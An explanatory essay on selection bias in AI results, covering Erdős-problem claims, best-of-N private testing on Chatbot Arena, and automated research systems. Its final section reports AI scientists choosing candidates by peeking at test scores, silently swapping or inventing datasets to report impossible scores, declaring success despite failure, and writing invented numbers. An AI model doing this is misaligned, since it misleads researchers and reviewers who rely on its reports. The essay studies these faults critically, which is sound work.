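The count of new solutions, once nine, had already fallen several times. It dropped as the researchers searched the literature and showed the solutions privately to outside experts, and again after they made the paper public. Every reduction came from identifying what was already in the literature, not from finding a mathematical error. The February 2026 version of the paper gives four new solutions and nine known ones, but a later survey, *From Solvers to Research* (2026), gives an earlier split of five and eight.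 An announcement made when the count was nine would have overstated the new results by a factor of more than two, and some readers would probably never have seen the correction.

Even grading correctness was less clear-cut than it appears in the table. Five mathematicians read Aletheia's first answer to Erdős problem 1051, about whether a certain kind of infinite sum must be irrational. Four accepted it, but the fifth thought one important step needed more justification, and they could not settle the disagreement. Feng and colleagues therefore used the output of a later run for this problem. They disclosed the substitution and published the raw output of both runs.

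### Correct answers to the wrong question

Most of the 50 empty solutions arose because the researchers had not given Aletheia the explanations on Bloom's site of how it uses certain technical terms. The agent often solved a problem under another legitimate meaning that made it easy. Better prompts would presumably have prevented some of these misreadings, so the gap between 63 and 13 is partly a result of the set-up.

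In other cases the problem itself was flawed. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75, a non-trivial question about infinite graphs, as the site listed it. Because the proof had no errors, it took outside experts to notice that Erdős had intended a different question. He had misstated the problem in one of his papers, and the site had copied it accurately.

Problem 654, one of the four new results, shows how thin the line can be. Erdős asked whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia found a simple counterexample. It put half the points on the vertical axis and half on the horizontal axis, each half in mirror-image pairs. From any point on one axis, the two members of a pair on the other axis are equally far away, so the n/2 points there give only n/4 different distances. Adding the points on its own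 axis, no point has as many as 3n/4 distances. (The coordinates are powers of 3 on one axis and powers of 2 on the other, which rules out four points on a circle.)

Elsewhere Erdős had added the condition that no three points lie on a line, which the counterexample clearly violates. Aletheia also tried the version with that condition and got it wrong. Feng and colleagues count the result as a partial solution, although it fully answers the question as the site then stated it. A stricter grader might have counted it among the 50.

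### Rediscoveries

For five of the nine problems that had already been solved, Aletheia found a solution stated explicitly in the literature. For the other four, it produced its own argument, and people later found an earlier solution. A 1981 paper answers problem 1089 in a passing remark, apparently without its authors realising that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

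The researchers searched Aletheia's reasoning logs for signs that it had copied the four solutions, and found none. But a model could still reproduce an argument from its training data without attribution, a risk that Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". Lean can't detect this because it checks only whether a proof is correct.

Hobbyists working with public models also mistook solved problems for open ones. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who also contributed to the DeepMind paper, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used a language model to solve problem 333. He believed it was the first Erdős problem an AI had solved autonomously before any human. Within hours another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. Aletheia had already found the 1977 solution in its December runs, but DeepMind had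 not yet released the results.

In January the engineer Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* quotes Tao calling it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem. The problem also turned out to have an earlier solution, although the model's proof was different.

Feng and colleagues write that human mathematicians very rarely duplicate published results in this way. They suspect that it happens so often with AI because the solutions are too simple to have attracted attention when people found them. That would also explain which problems were solved, since these had stayed open more because they were obscure than because they were difficult. Feng and colleagues think the right expert could easily have answered every question they answered, with the possible exception of 1051, and that none of the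 four new solutions would merit a research paper by itself.

### A public record of failed attempts

Barreto and Price had been giving batches of problems to the models. On January 4 they found a solution to problem 728, and this time nobody could locate an earlier one. News of the result spread widely, but it left out how many problems they had tried first. On January 17, Tao posted remarks on reporting bias with this kind of omission in mind. In the same post, he praised the mathematician Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven for starting a public record of both successful and failed attempts to solve open problems with leading models.

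Their website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, covers Erdős problems and questions from MathOverflow, a forum for research mathematicians. Most of the early attempts used GPT-5.2 Pro. A "solved" status means only that the model claimed a solution. Human reviewers can add a label, such as "incorrect", "known" for a result already in the literature, "trivial" for one that follows at once from standard results, or "technicality" for an answer that satisfies the wording but misses the intended problem. These labels match the reasons DeepMind's count of successes shrank, and they let readers decide how strictly to count.

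Tao judged from the record that the true success rate on Erdős problems was "only on the level of a percentage point or two". With more than 600 problems open, even that rate would produce about six to twelve successes, enough for a steady run of announcements. He added that the successes were overwhelmingly among the easier problems and that the median Erdős problem was not yet within reach.

DeepMind's sweep gives a similar rate, 1.9%, if known solutions count as successes, and 0.6% if they don't. Tao did not specify whether his figure included known solutions. He also gave one to two percent as the share of open Erdős problems simple enough for the AI tools of the time to solve with little human help, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. That share is different from the success rate per run, which would be 1% if 2% of problems were within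 reach and a model solved each of those in half its runs.

A volunteer record can't remove the bias completely. Anyone may submit attempts, but people have as little to gain from uploading a failed attempt as from posting about it. The DeepMind sweep is stronger evidence on this point because the researchers took every problem the site marked as open, so they could not leave out the unpromising ones afterwards. Feng and colleagues say they reported the failures prominently on Tao's advice.

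In April Tao was still describing AI's record in mathematics as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures", in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. He said in his lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, published as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), that "successes are announced and failures are not". He and three colleagues had counted their own failures when they tried AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches for better mathematical constructions by evolving computer programs, on 67 problems. They reported that it improved on the best known result for 23, equalled it for 36 and fell short on eight.

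### Stronger models and harder problems

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (November 2026) states that the January results are generally regarded as low-hanging fruit, and that problem 728 was minor and solvable by known methods. In the spring, Price got a solution to problem 1196 from GPT-5.4 Pro with a single prompt. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, prominent mathematicians had tried this problem without success, and the model seems to have used a method that was new for problems of that type.

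In May a separate DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The 353 were problems that volunteers had already translated into Lean, so a computer could check every proof. The count of nine still needed human interpretation. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the 353 were formal statements, and that some problems had several, either for their separate parts or for weaker and stronger variants. The nine successes belonged to seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. The total of 353 also counts some problems more than once, so four out of 353 would not be an accurate success rate either.

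Bloom had long objected to using his list as a benchmark, since the problems differ so much in difficulty and in how much effort people have put into them. He and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI therefore built a benchmark from harder problems. From the 652 still open in August 2026, Bloom picked the 68 conjectures he found most interesting and difficult, each worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. The set was fixed before any model ran. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a single run, a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours.

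A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none. Epoch AI reports that Bloom estimates AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. The 3% here is therefore a far greater achievement than the 2% in January, when some of the successes were at the level of student exercises.

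Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same set of runs, the best known of the three. Erdős asked in 1931 how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if every subset of them has a different sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property, and he conjectured that no other choice could do better by more than a constant factor. Astra showed that some choices can do better than that. The run cost $405, which was over the published budget, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score and reported it separately. A developer that hadn't published a budget would have had an incentive to count it.

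They then made further runs with Astra, some with larger budgets, which brought the total to five of the 68 conjectures. All the runs together cost more than $220,000.

| Erdős problem | Runs that resolved it |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 other conjectures | 0 of 172 in total |

Astra resolved both conjectures in the official score in every run, so luck had little to do with those results. Problems 548 and 571 could easily have stayed unsolved if the researchers had stopped sooner. The zeros in the last row are weak evidence that Astra can't solve those conjectures, since each had only about three runs. If Astra could solve a problem in 20% of runs, it would still fail three times in a row about half the time.

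### The work of checking

The longest and hardest job in DeepMind's sweep, which the researchers had not expected, was checking whether correct solutions answered the intended question and whether they were already in the literature. Using Lean would have eliminated the 137 flawed answers, but as Feng and colleagues note, formal verification can't detect a misread problem or an overlooked earlier solution.

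Volunteers do much of this work on Bloom's site. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) credits the user KoishiChan with a strong record of finding earlier solutions to problems that people believed AI had solved. After the release of GPT-5.5, Tao reported that nearly twenty claimed full or partial solutions were awaiting assessment, up from one or two at a time before. Bloom told Quanta that people were posting AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human had read or would ever read.

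*FrontierMath Erdős* does part of the checking before the runs. Bloom chose or reviewed the Lean statement of each conjecture, and the proof checker rejects any submission that proves a different one. Avoiding misreadings therefore takes the same effort whether one model tries the problems or fifty do. This approach works for 68 conjectures selected by the person who runs the database, but would be much harder for a search over thousands of problems in every field. *Bolzano* (2026), for example, reports 3,800 automated attempts on open questions extracted from research papers, and people still have to assess its outputs afterwards.

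Feng and colleagues think that claims about AI accelerating mathematics usually leave out the hours people spend on wrong answers and literature searches. The results of the December sweep include the number of answers but not those hours. For each apparently new result, the graders dealt with about 34 flawed answers, 12 or 13 correct answers to the wrong question, and two solutions that were already in the literature.

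## Private testing of many model variants on Chatbot Arena

In the spring of 2025, researchers reported that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, then the most influential ranking of AI models, before releasing Llama 4. A model's score on a leaderboard is a noisy estimate, so the highest of many scores is usually too high. The site's operators replied that such testing barely affects the scores. Separating luck from real differences between the variants resolves much of the disagreement.

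### How votes become ratings

University researchers launched Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, in May 2023. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. By spring 2025, visitors had cast about three million votes.

The operators turn these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports and online games. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the probability that a voter prefers A is

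1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A model rated 400 points above its opponent wins ten votes for each one it loses. A 100-point lead gives it 64% of the votes, and a 20-point lead gives it 53%. The published ratings are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable, so a model gains more from beating a strong opponent than from beating a weak one.

Each rating has a sampling error, because it depends on which prompts and voters the model happened to get. Two copies of the same model should split the votes between them evenly, but in any finite sample one will usually come out ahead. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard error (the typical sampling error) after n votes against evenly matched opponents as 347.4/√n rating points. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, 10 after about 1,200 and 6.3 after 3,000. The true figure is somewhat larger, since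 the opponents' ratings are also estimates.

### The 27 variants attributed to Meta

Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a company that submits its own models to the site. They began the study after noticing that voters were seeing one of Cohere's models less often than its competitors. When they asked the operators about this in November 2024, they learned that some companies were privately testing several model variants.

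Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 pairings from Chatbot Arena, about 150 a day, and asked the anonymous models who they were. Twenty-seven gave replies identifying them as Llama or as trained by Meta. The researchers attributed ten others to Google and seven to Amazon. They found 16 more Meta models in a smaller sample from the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43.

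A model's answer about who made it is imperfect evidence. The site's own experimental routing systems mostly answered that they were ChatGPT. The evidence is also thin for seven of the 27 models attributed to Meta, unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, which identified themselves between one and four times each. But the count could also be too low, because 14 private models never gave answers that identified their developer. The site's operators did not dispute the count in their published reply.

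Under the site's rules, a company received the results of its private tests, and the public saw only the score of a model that the company released. A company could therefore test 27 variants, release the one with the highest score and leave the other 26 scores unpublished. This practice is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of variants tested. Singh and her colleagues never saw the private scores, so they could not calculate how much Meta gained. Some of Meta's 27 variants may also have been models of different sizes or successive versions, rather than candidates competing for one place on the leaderboard.

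### The best of 27 equally good models

Suppose all 27 variants have a true rating of 1,300, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The probability that the highest error is below x standard deviations is Φ(x)²⁷, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so the highest error averages about 2.0 standard deviations, or 20 points. The winning variant's expected score is therefore about 1,320, even though its true rating is 1,300.

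| Equally good variants tested | Expected best score, in standard errors above the truth | Inflation with 1,200 votes each | Inflation with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 | 14.3 |

The first few variants cause most of the inflation. With 1,200 votes per variant, going from one variant to three adds 8.5 points, while going from 27 to 50 adds only 2.5. Singh and colleagues use a common approximation, √(2 ln N) standard errors for N variants, which is too high when N is this small. For 27 variants it gives 2.57 standard errors, or about 26 points of inflation instead of 20.

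### When the variants really differ

In practice, developers test variants because they expect some to be better than others. Let s be the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings and e the standard error of each score. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), and the best of 27 variants should score about 2.0 of these standard deviations above the average. If the true ratings are also normally distributed, a share s²/(s² + e²) of this lead is real and the rest is luck. When e is 10 points, the lead divides as follows.

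| Spread of true ratings (s) | Winner's expected lead over the average variant | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 points | 0 points | 20 points |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

When the variants differ more in quality, the winner's lead is larger but the part due to luck is smaller, because a clearly better variant can win without luck.

In their simulation, Singh and colleagues drew ratings from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200, kept the highest, and repeated this 100 times for each number of variants up to 50. The main text gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but an appendix to the revised version gives 50 points from 20. These figures can't come from the same distribution, because the first implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

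The operators had made a similar objection in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. They argued that the result depended only on the choice of variance, and that the simulation did not separate differences between models from random error. They wrote that only the random error was a problem, since "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

For identical variants, the operators and Singh and colleagues estimate similar gains. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes, the operators' simulation gives a gain of about 11 points, and Singh and colleagues' approximation gives 17.7. The exact expected maximum is 14.3.

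Chatbot Arena's operators disagree with Singh and colleagues about whether the top-scoring variant's lead is bias when the variants differ in quality. For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each and true ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points, Singh and colleagues put the bias at about 56 points and stress that it would not disappear even with unlimited votes. The top-scoring variant's exact expected lead over the average variant is about 47 points, of which roughly 43 are real improvement and four are luck. Only the real improvement would remain with unlimited votes, so the operators are right that it shouldn't count as an error in the released model's score.

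The paper has a better argument about fairness between companies. In another simulation, a company whose variants are weaker on average ranks higher because it can choose the best of several, while its competitor submits only one. If the chosen variant really is better, the leaderboard ranks the two released models correctly, but readers would be wrong to conclude that the higher-ranked company generally builds better models.

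### The live experiment

In March 2025 the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the operators that they were the same. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B. Both had looked like strong candidates in Cohere's internal tests, but they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

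The operators complained that the paper had left out the error ranges, which were ±27 points for the higher-scoring copy of the small model and around ±20 for the other. If these are the usual 95% ranges, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 17 points. Chance could then easily produce a 17-point gap, as the operators said.

A company that published only the higher score would also be exploiting this random error. With errors this large, choosing the higher-scoring of two identical copies adds about seven points on average. The 38-point gap between the larger variants is harder to attribute to chance and probably reflects some real difference in how much voters liked them. A single pair is little evidence of how widely the scores of 27 variants would vary.

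### What fresh votes can show

The operators can separate luck from improvement by discarding the votes used to choose the variant and collecting new ones on it. The errors in the new votes are independent of the selection, so the expected new score is the variant's true rating. If the 27 variants were equally good, the winner's score should fall by about 20 points. If their true ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, it should fall by about nine and remain 36 points above the average variant's.

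A retest with 1,200 votes also has an error of about 10 points, so a lucky winner's score may not fall visibly. With 20,000 new votes, the error would be about 2.5 points, small enough to reveal a 20-point inflation.

The inflation also depends on whether the operators discard the old votes or add the new ones to them. If they keep the old votes, the inflation shrinks only as those votes become a smaller share of the total. A variant that was 20 points too high after 1,200 votes would still be 10 points too high after 2,400 votes and two points too high after 12,000. The bias therefore fades as votes accumulate, as the operators say, but it is largest when the score first appears, which is when a company is most likely to advertise it.

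A retest works only if the released model is the one voters saw in the private test. Meta's entry at the launch of Llama 4, an experimental version of Maverick, took second place. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that many users assumed it was the public release, then noticed that the public release lacked its expressive, emoji-filled answers. New votes on the experimental version could have confirmed that voters liked it, but they would not have measured the quality of the model available to the public.

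More votes from the same visitors also cannot show whether a model is better at anything besides pleasing them. Private testing also gives companies prompts from the site, which they can use to tune a model to its voters. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a small model, varying only the share of training data that came from the site. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. The site's operators defended pre-release testing in a statement quoted by The Decoder, calling it "a positive thing" if it helped models suit the preferences of millions of people. That may be true for someone choosing a chatbot, but it is less reassuring for someone who treats the leaderboard as a measure of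 general ability.

### The operators' reply and the authors' revision

The operators first responded on X that their policy already stopped companies from "just reporting the highest score they received during testing", because they published only the score of the released model. Willison (2025) objected in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that this missed the point. The policy stops a company from advertising the score of a model it never releases, but the company can still release whichever variant scored highest.

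A longer reply from Arena went through the paper's claims one by one. Besides the statistical objections, it made these points:

- **Access to private testing.** Any company could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and large companies submitted more because they developed more. The operators said they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never tested privately before their study. They also found no private models from academic laboratories, and inferred that only some developers knew about the option.
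- **The "unstated policy".** The operators said that rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 1, 2024. The rules from that date, published by LMSYS (2024), the university group that started the site, do limit the leaderboard to models that other people can use. But the operators also promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every company may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing rules were unclear on this.
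- **The share of open models.** The operators put open models at 40.9% of the site's data and accused the paper of implying a share of 8.8%. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models whose weights alone are public. Together these come to 38.6%, so most of the dispute was about what counts as open.
- **The gain from training on the site's data.** The operators noted that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the doubled win rate did not show what would happen with human voters. The revised abstract attributes the gain to ArenaHard.

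Singh and colleagues revised the paper in May 2025. They calculated the gain separately for identical and differing variants, and conceded that for identical ones the bias disappears as votes accumulate. In the abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, they kept their main conclusion that choosing which scores to disclose biases the ratings. The abstract no longer names Meta, but describes a provider that tested 27 private variants before making public one that ranked second.

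"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly called for the operators to permanently publish every variant's score, including those from private tests. It also called for a public limit on private variants, and suggested three at a time for each company. That limit would not be enough, because the highest-scoring of three equally good variants still gains an average of 8.5 points by chance when the standard error is 10 points, and a company could test another three later.

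### The present rules

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on April 30, 2026, allows all companies to test multiple variants before release, "subject to our system's constraints", and sets no numerical limit. Each variant gets an anonymous label and stays on the site until its rating stabilises, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the company withdraws it. The operators then send the results to the company privately and remove the variant. The policy does not require anyone to publish the scores of unreleased variants.

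If the company releases a model that it tested anonymously, the operators label its score preliminary until the model has received enough fresh votes. In 2025 they promised this label only when a company tested more than ten models in parallel, and it would be removed after 2,000 fresh votes. The label now applies however many variants the company tested, but the policy no longer specifies how many votes are enough. It also doesn't specify whether the votes from private testing still count towards the final score.

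The rules are stricter once a model is public. The company can't stop the test, and the operators will publish the score when it ends. If a model first appears on the leaderboard shortly before its public release, the company must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. This requirement addresses the Llama 4 problem, but readers still can't tell whether a high score belongs to the only variant tested or to the best of 27.

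Willison asked for a footnote beside the top model giving the number of variants tested and all their scores. From the number alone, readers could calculate an upper limit on the expected gain from luck, which is about 22 points for 27 variants with at least 1,000 votes each. From the scores, they could estimate how much of the winner's lead was luck. If the 27 scores varied by about as much as the sampling error, the variants were probably equally good and most of the lead was luck. If they varied by much more, most of the lead was probably real.

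## Automated research systems that select their own best results

An automated research system, which developers often call an "AI scientist", proposes hypotheses, runs experiments, scores the outcomes, keeps some and writes a paper about them. Software therefore chooses which results to report, whereas people chose which variant to release on Chatbot Arena. The system's results are usually noisy, so leaving out the failures can make a false finding look true. It can also make a finding seem to have taken fewer trials than it did.

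### How an AI scientist works

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built The AI Scientist with university researchers in Oxford and Vancouver. The system works only on machine learning, where experiments can run entirely on a computer. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it gets from an idea to a paper.

A language model proposes research ideas and discards any that closely resemble published work. The experiments then go through four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method one at a time to see which matter. Within each stage, the system builds a tree of experiments in which each node is a piece of code with its results. If the code crashes, the system marks the node as buggy and may try to repair it later. A model picks which working nodes to develop further,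 based on their performance figures, how training went and the quality of the plots. When a stage ends, a model compares the nodes at the tips of the tree and keeps the most promising one as the start of the next stage. Finally, the system writes up the results, and a separate program, the Automated Reviewer, grades the paper.

An earlier version of the AI Scientist carried out its plan one step after another. Its experiments were often short-sighted, so the developers added a tree search, according to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025).

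The system selects among ideas, among nodes, and at the end of each stage, and someone may then pick the best of the finished papers. Choosing what to pursue is a normal part of research, but selection distorts the record when the system keeps a result because of its high score and then reports that same score as the finding.

As a partial safeguard, the developers made the system rerun experiments with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices made during training) and report the average and spread of the results. This can expose a result that came from a lucky seed, but if every rerun uses the same test data, it can't expose one that came from luck in that data.

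Lu and colleagues also found that the Automated Reviewer gave higher scores to papers from searches with more nodes. A larger search may well find better experiments, but it will also find results that look better by chance, and the reviewer's scores don't distinguish between the two.

### The arithmetic of multiple comparisons

Suppose a system tests 20 hypotheses, there is no real effect behind any of them, and it uses the conventional 5% threshold for significance. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is

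1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

When an automated research system runs many tests and reports only the best result, the chance that the result is a false positive grows with the number of tests. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. The chance of at least one false positive follows the same formula as pass@k, with the false positive rate in place of the success rate. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false positive rate, five tests give a 23% chance of at least one false positive, and 100 tests give a 99.4% chance.

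The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false positive back to just under 5%. But readers can make this correction only if they know how many tests were run. If a paper reports one test with a p-value of 0.03 and omits 19 others with larger p-values, the result will look significant, even though chance alone would produce at least one p-value that small in 20 tests 46% of the time (1 − 0.97²⁰).

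The 64% figure is too high when the tests overlap. An agent that tries 20 small variations of one idea on one dataset will tend to get similar answers. If all 20 were effectively the same test, the chance of a false positive would be 5%. For most automated searches, the chance is probably somewhere between 5% and 64%.

Machine learning papers often report accuracy instead of p-values, and the field has its own protection against this problem. Researchers fit each model on a training set, choose between models on a validation set, and measure the winner once on a separate test set. The winner's validation score will be too high, like the score of the best of 27 variants on Chatbot Arena. Its test score is still fair because that score played no part in the choice. The protection fails if the system has access to the test scores before it chooses.

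### Choosing between conflicting scores

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two open-source systems select their own best results. The systems were the second version of The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, which can work with or without human researchers. The task was to decide whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. Luo and colleagues invented the task for the study so that the models could not have seen it in their training data.

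The systems carried out 20 research projects on this task. The researchers took five candidates from each project that ranked in the same order on every measure. Each candidate was a complete experiment with its plan, code and results. They made a second version of each set with the test scores reversed, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. They gave each version of each set ten times to the part of the system that decides which candidate to keep, for 200 selections in each condition. A selector that did not use test scores would choose the same way in both conditions.

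| Candidate's rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

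After the reversal, AI Scientist v2 kept the worst candidate in almost half of the selections, which it had never done before. Agent Laboratory changed less and still chose the best candidate more often than any other. In both systems, a language model judges the candidates using information that includes the test results. Agent Laboratory scores each candidate separately, while AI Scientist v2 compares all five at once, which may make a high test score stand out more.

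The experiment shows what the selectors respond to, but not how much they inflate results in ordinary projects, where validation and test scores mostly agree. With the 10,000 test examples used here and an accuracy of around 70%, choosing the best of five equally good candidates by test score would add at most about half a percentage point. With only 100 test examples, it could add about five points, and more if there were more candidates.

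Developers could remove this bias by withholding the test results until the system has chosen a candidate. Newer models might also flag a candidate that scores poorly in validation but very well on the test, but it would be unwise to rely on that when hiding the scores is so easy.

### Choices that the papers left out

Automated research systems can also be selective before they have any results to compare, when they choose which datasets to use. The researchers offered the systems 20 datasets in five tiers of difficulty and asked them to pick four. When the list included the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of AI Scientist v2's picks came from the easiest tier, compared with 18% when the list left those scores out. Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list, regardless of difficulty, in 82% of the runs where it made a choice.

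In another experiment, the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so a method that had learned the true rule should score about 80% or 70%. AI Scientist v2 reported scores above this ceiling in five of 20 runs, including three of 100%. It had used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, and the researchers found no sign that it had trained on the test data. Some of the finished papers didn't mention the change of dataset, so their readers could not have known that 100% was impossible on the original data.

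Some undisclosed choices did not make the system's results look better. Luo and colleagues also supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the errors so that one would come out lower. When one particular measure was listed first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the lower score. This seems more like carelessness than an attempt to inflate the results, and they found no evidence that either system deliberately misused the measures.

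### Auditing the manuscript and the logs

To test whether a reviewer could catch such faults, the researchers had a language model audit projects using written rules for recognising each fault. Half of the projects had the fault in question, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 51.4% of the time with the manuscript alone and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code as well.

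Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) published a revised version of the study in the journal PNAS, again titled *The more you automate, the less you see*. They added a fifth fault, undisclosed changes to the dataset. In this version, the auditor's accuracy was 53.7% from the manuscript and 81.5% with logs and code.

The 2025 version reports results separately for each fault. From the manuscript alone, the auditor caught 32% of the projects that selectively reported their best results and wrongly flagged 25% of the clean ones. With logs and code, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%. If a conference received 100 automated papers and ten had this fault, the auditor with full access would catch about seven of them, but it would also flag about 24 of the 90 clean papers. Its flags could help the conference decide which logs a person should read, but they would be a poor basis for rejecting papers.

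Both auditing results come from a language model, and expert human reviewers might do better with the manuscript. The auditor also had an advantage over a real reviewer, because the researchers had planted some of the faults and written rules for exactly those kinds of fault. But even an excellent reviewer would need complete logs to count all the experiments that were run, including discarded ones that the manuscript never mentions.

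### Three papers at a workshop

Some of The AI Scientist-v2's unsuccessful attempts are also public. In 2025 its team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that three of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which three. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33, above the average acceptance threshold. The other two scored below it.

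The team had agreed beforehand to withdraw all three papers whatever the outcome, and submitted to no other venue. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the successful paper. That paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about ideas that had failed to improve deep learning, so the system was not presenting a lucky positive finding as a reliable one.

The success rate of one in three is per submission, and three submissions are too few to estimate the long-run rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 91%. For comparison, the workshop accepted 70% of papers.

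People had also selected among the papers before the reviewers saw any. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that the team looked through the generated papers and submitted the three it thought best, considering both quality and diversity. It does not say how many papers the team chose from. If there were 30 and none of the other 27 would have passed, the success rate was 3% of the papers generated.

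Lu and colleagues add that staff selected the most promising outputs at every stage. They point out that without this filtering the same papers would still have appeared, "just along with other papers and, thus, at a greater total cost". That is a fair defence of the claim that an AI system can write a paper that passes peer review. But to work out how often it does so, or at what cost, readers need the number of papers and ideas that the staff set aside.

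Software could take over this filtering, but the Automated Reviewer would be lenient. Lu and colleagues tested it on conference papers from 2025 and found that its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers, was 66%. Human reviewers scored the same in an earlier experiment at another conference, but they made very different errors. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected and turned down 17% of those that deserved acceptance. For the human reviewers, these figures were 17% and 52%.

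This matters when most of the candidates are bad. If five of every 100 generated papers are good enough, the Automated Reviewer would pass about four good papers and 49 bad ones. The human reviewers would pass two or three good ones and 16 bad ones.

Other tests of automated research have reported the failures. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four research ideas that a team ran through its own system. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and one led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a venue for AI-written research. One recurring problem was that the system declared success despite obvious failure. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises an independent test that Joeran Beel and colleagues ran on the first AI Scientist. Coding errors ruined five of the system's 12 proposed experiments, and four of the seven resulting papers contained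 wrong or invented numbers. A reader who saw only the best of those seven papers would think much better of the system than Beel's team did.

### The literature that the systems read

An AI scientist takes its ideas from published research that people have already filtered. Of the 82 articles on machine learning for fluid equations that McGreivy and Hakim reviewed, only about 16 claimed to beat a strong conventional method, based on percentages that Lee cites. Most of the others used a weak method for comparison, which can reverse the conclusion. If a neural network runs ten times faster than one conventional program, but a better conventional program runs 50 times faster than the first, the network is five times slower than the better program.

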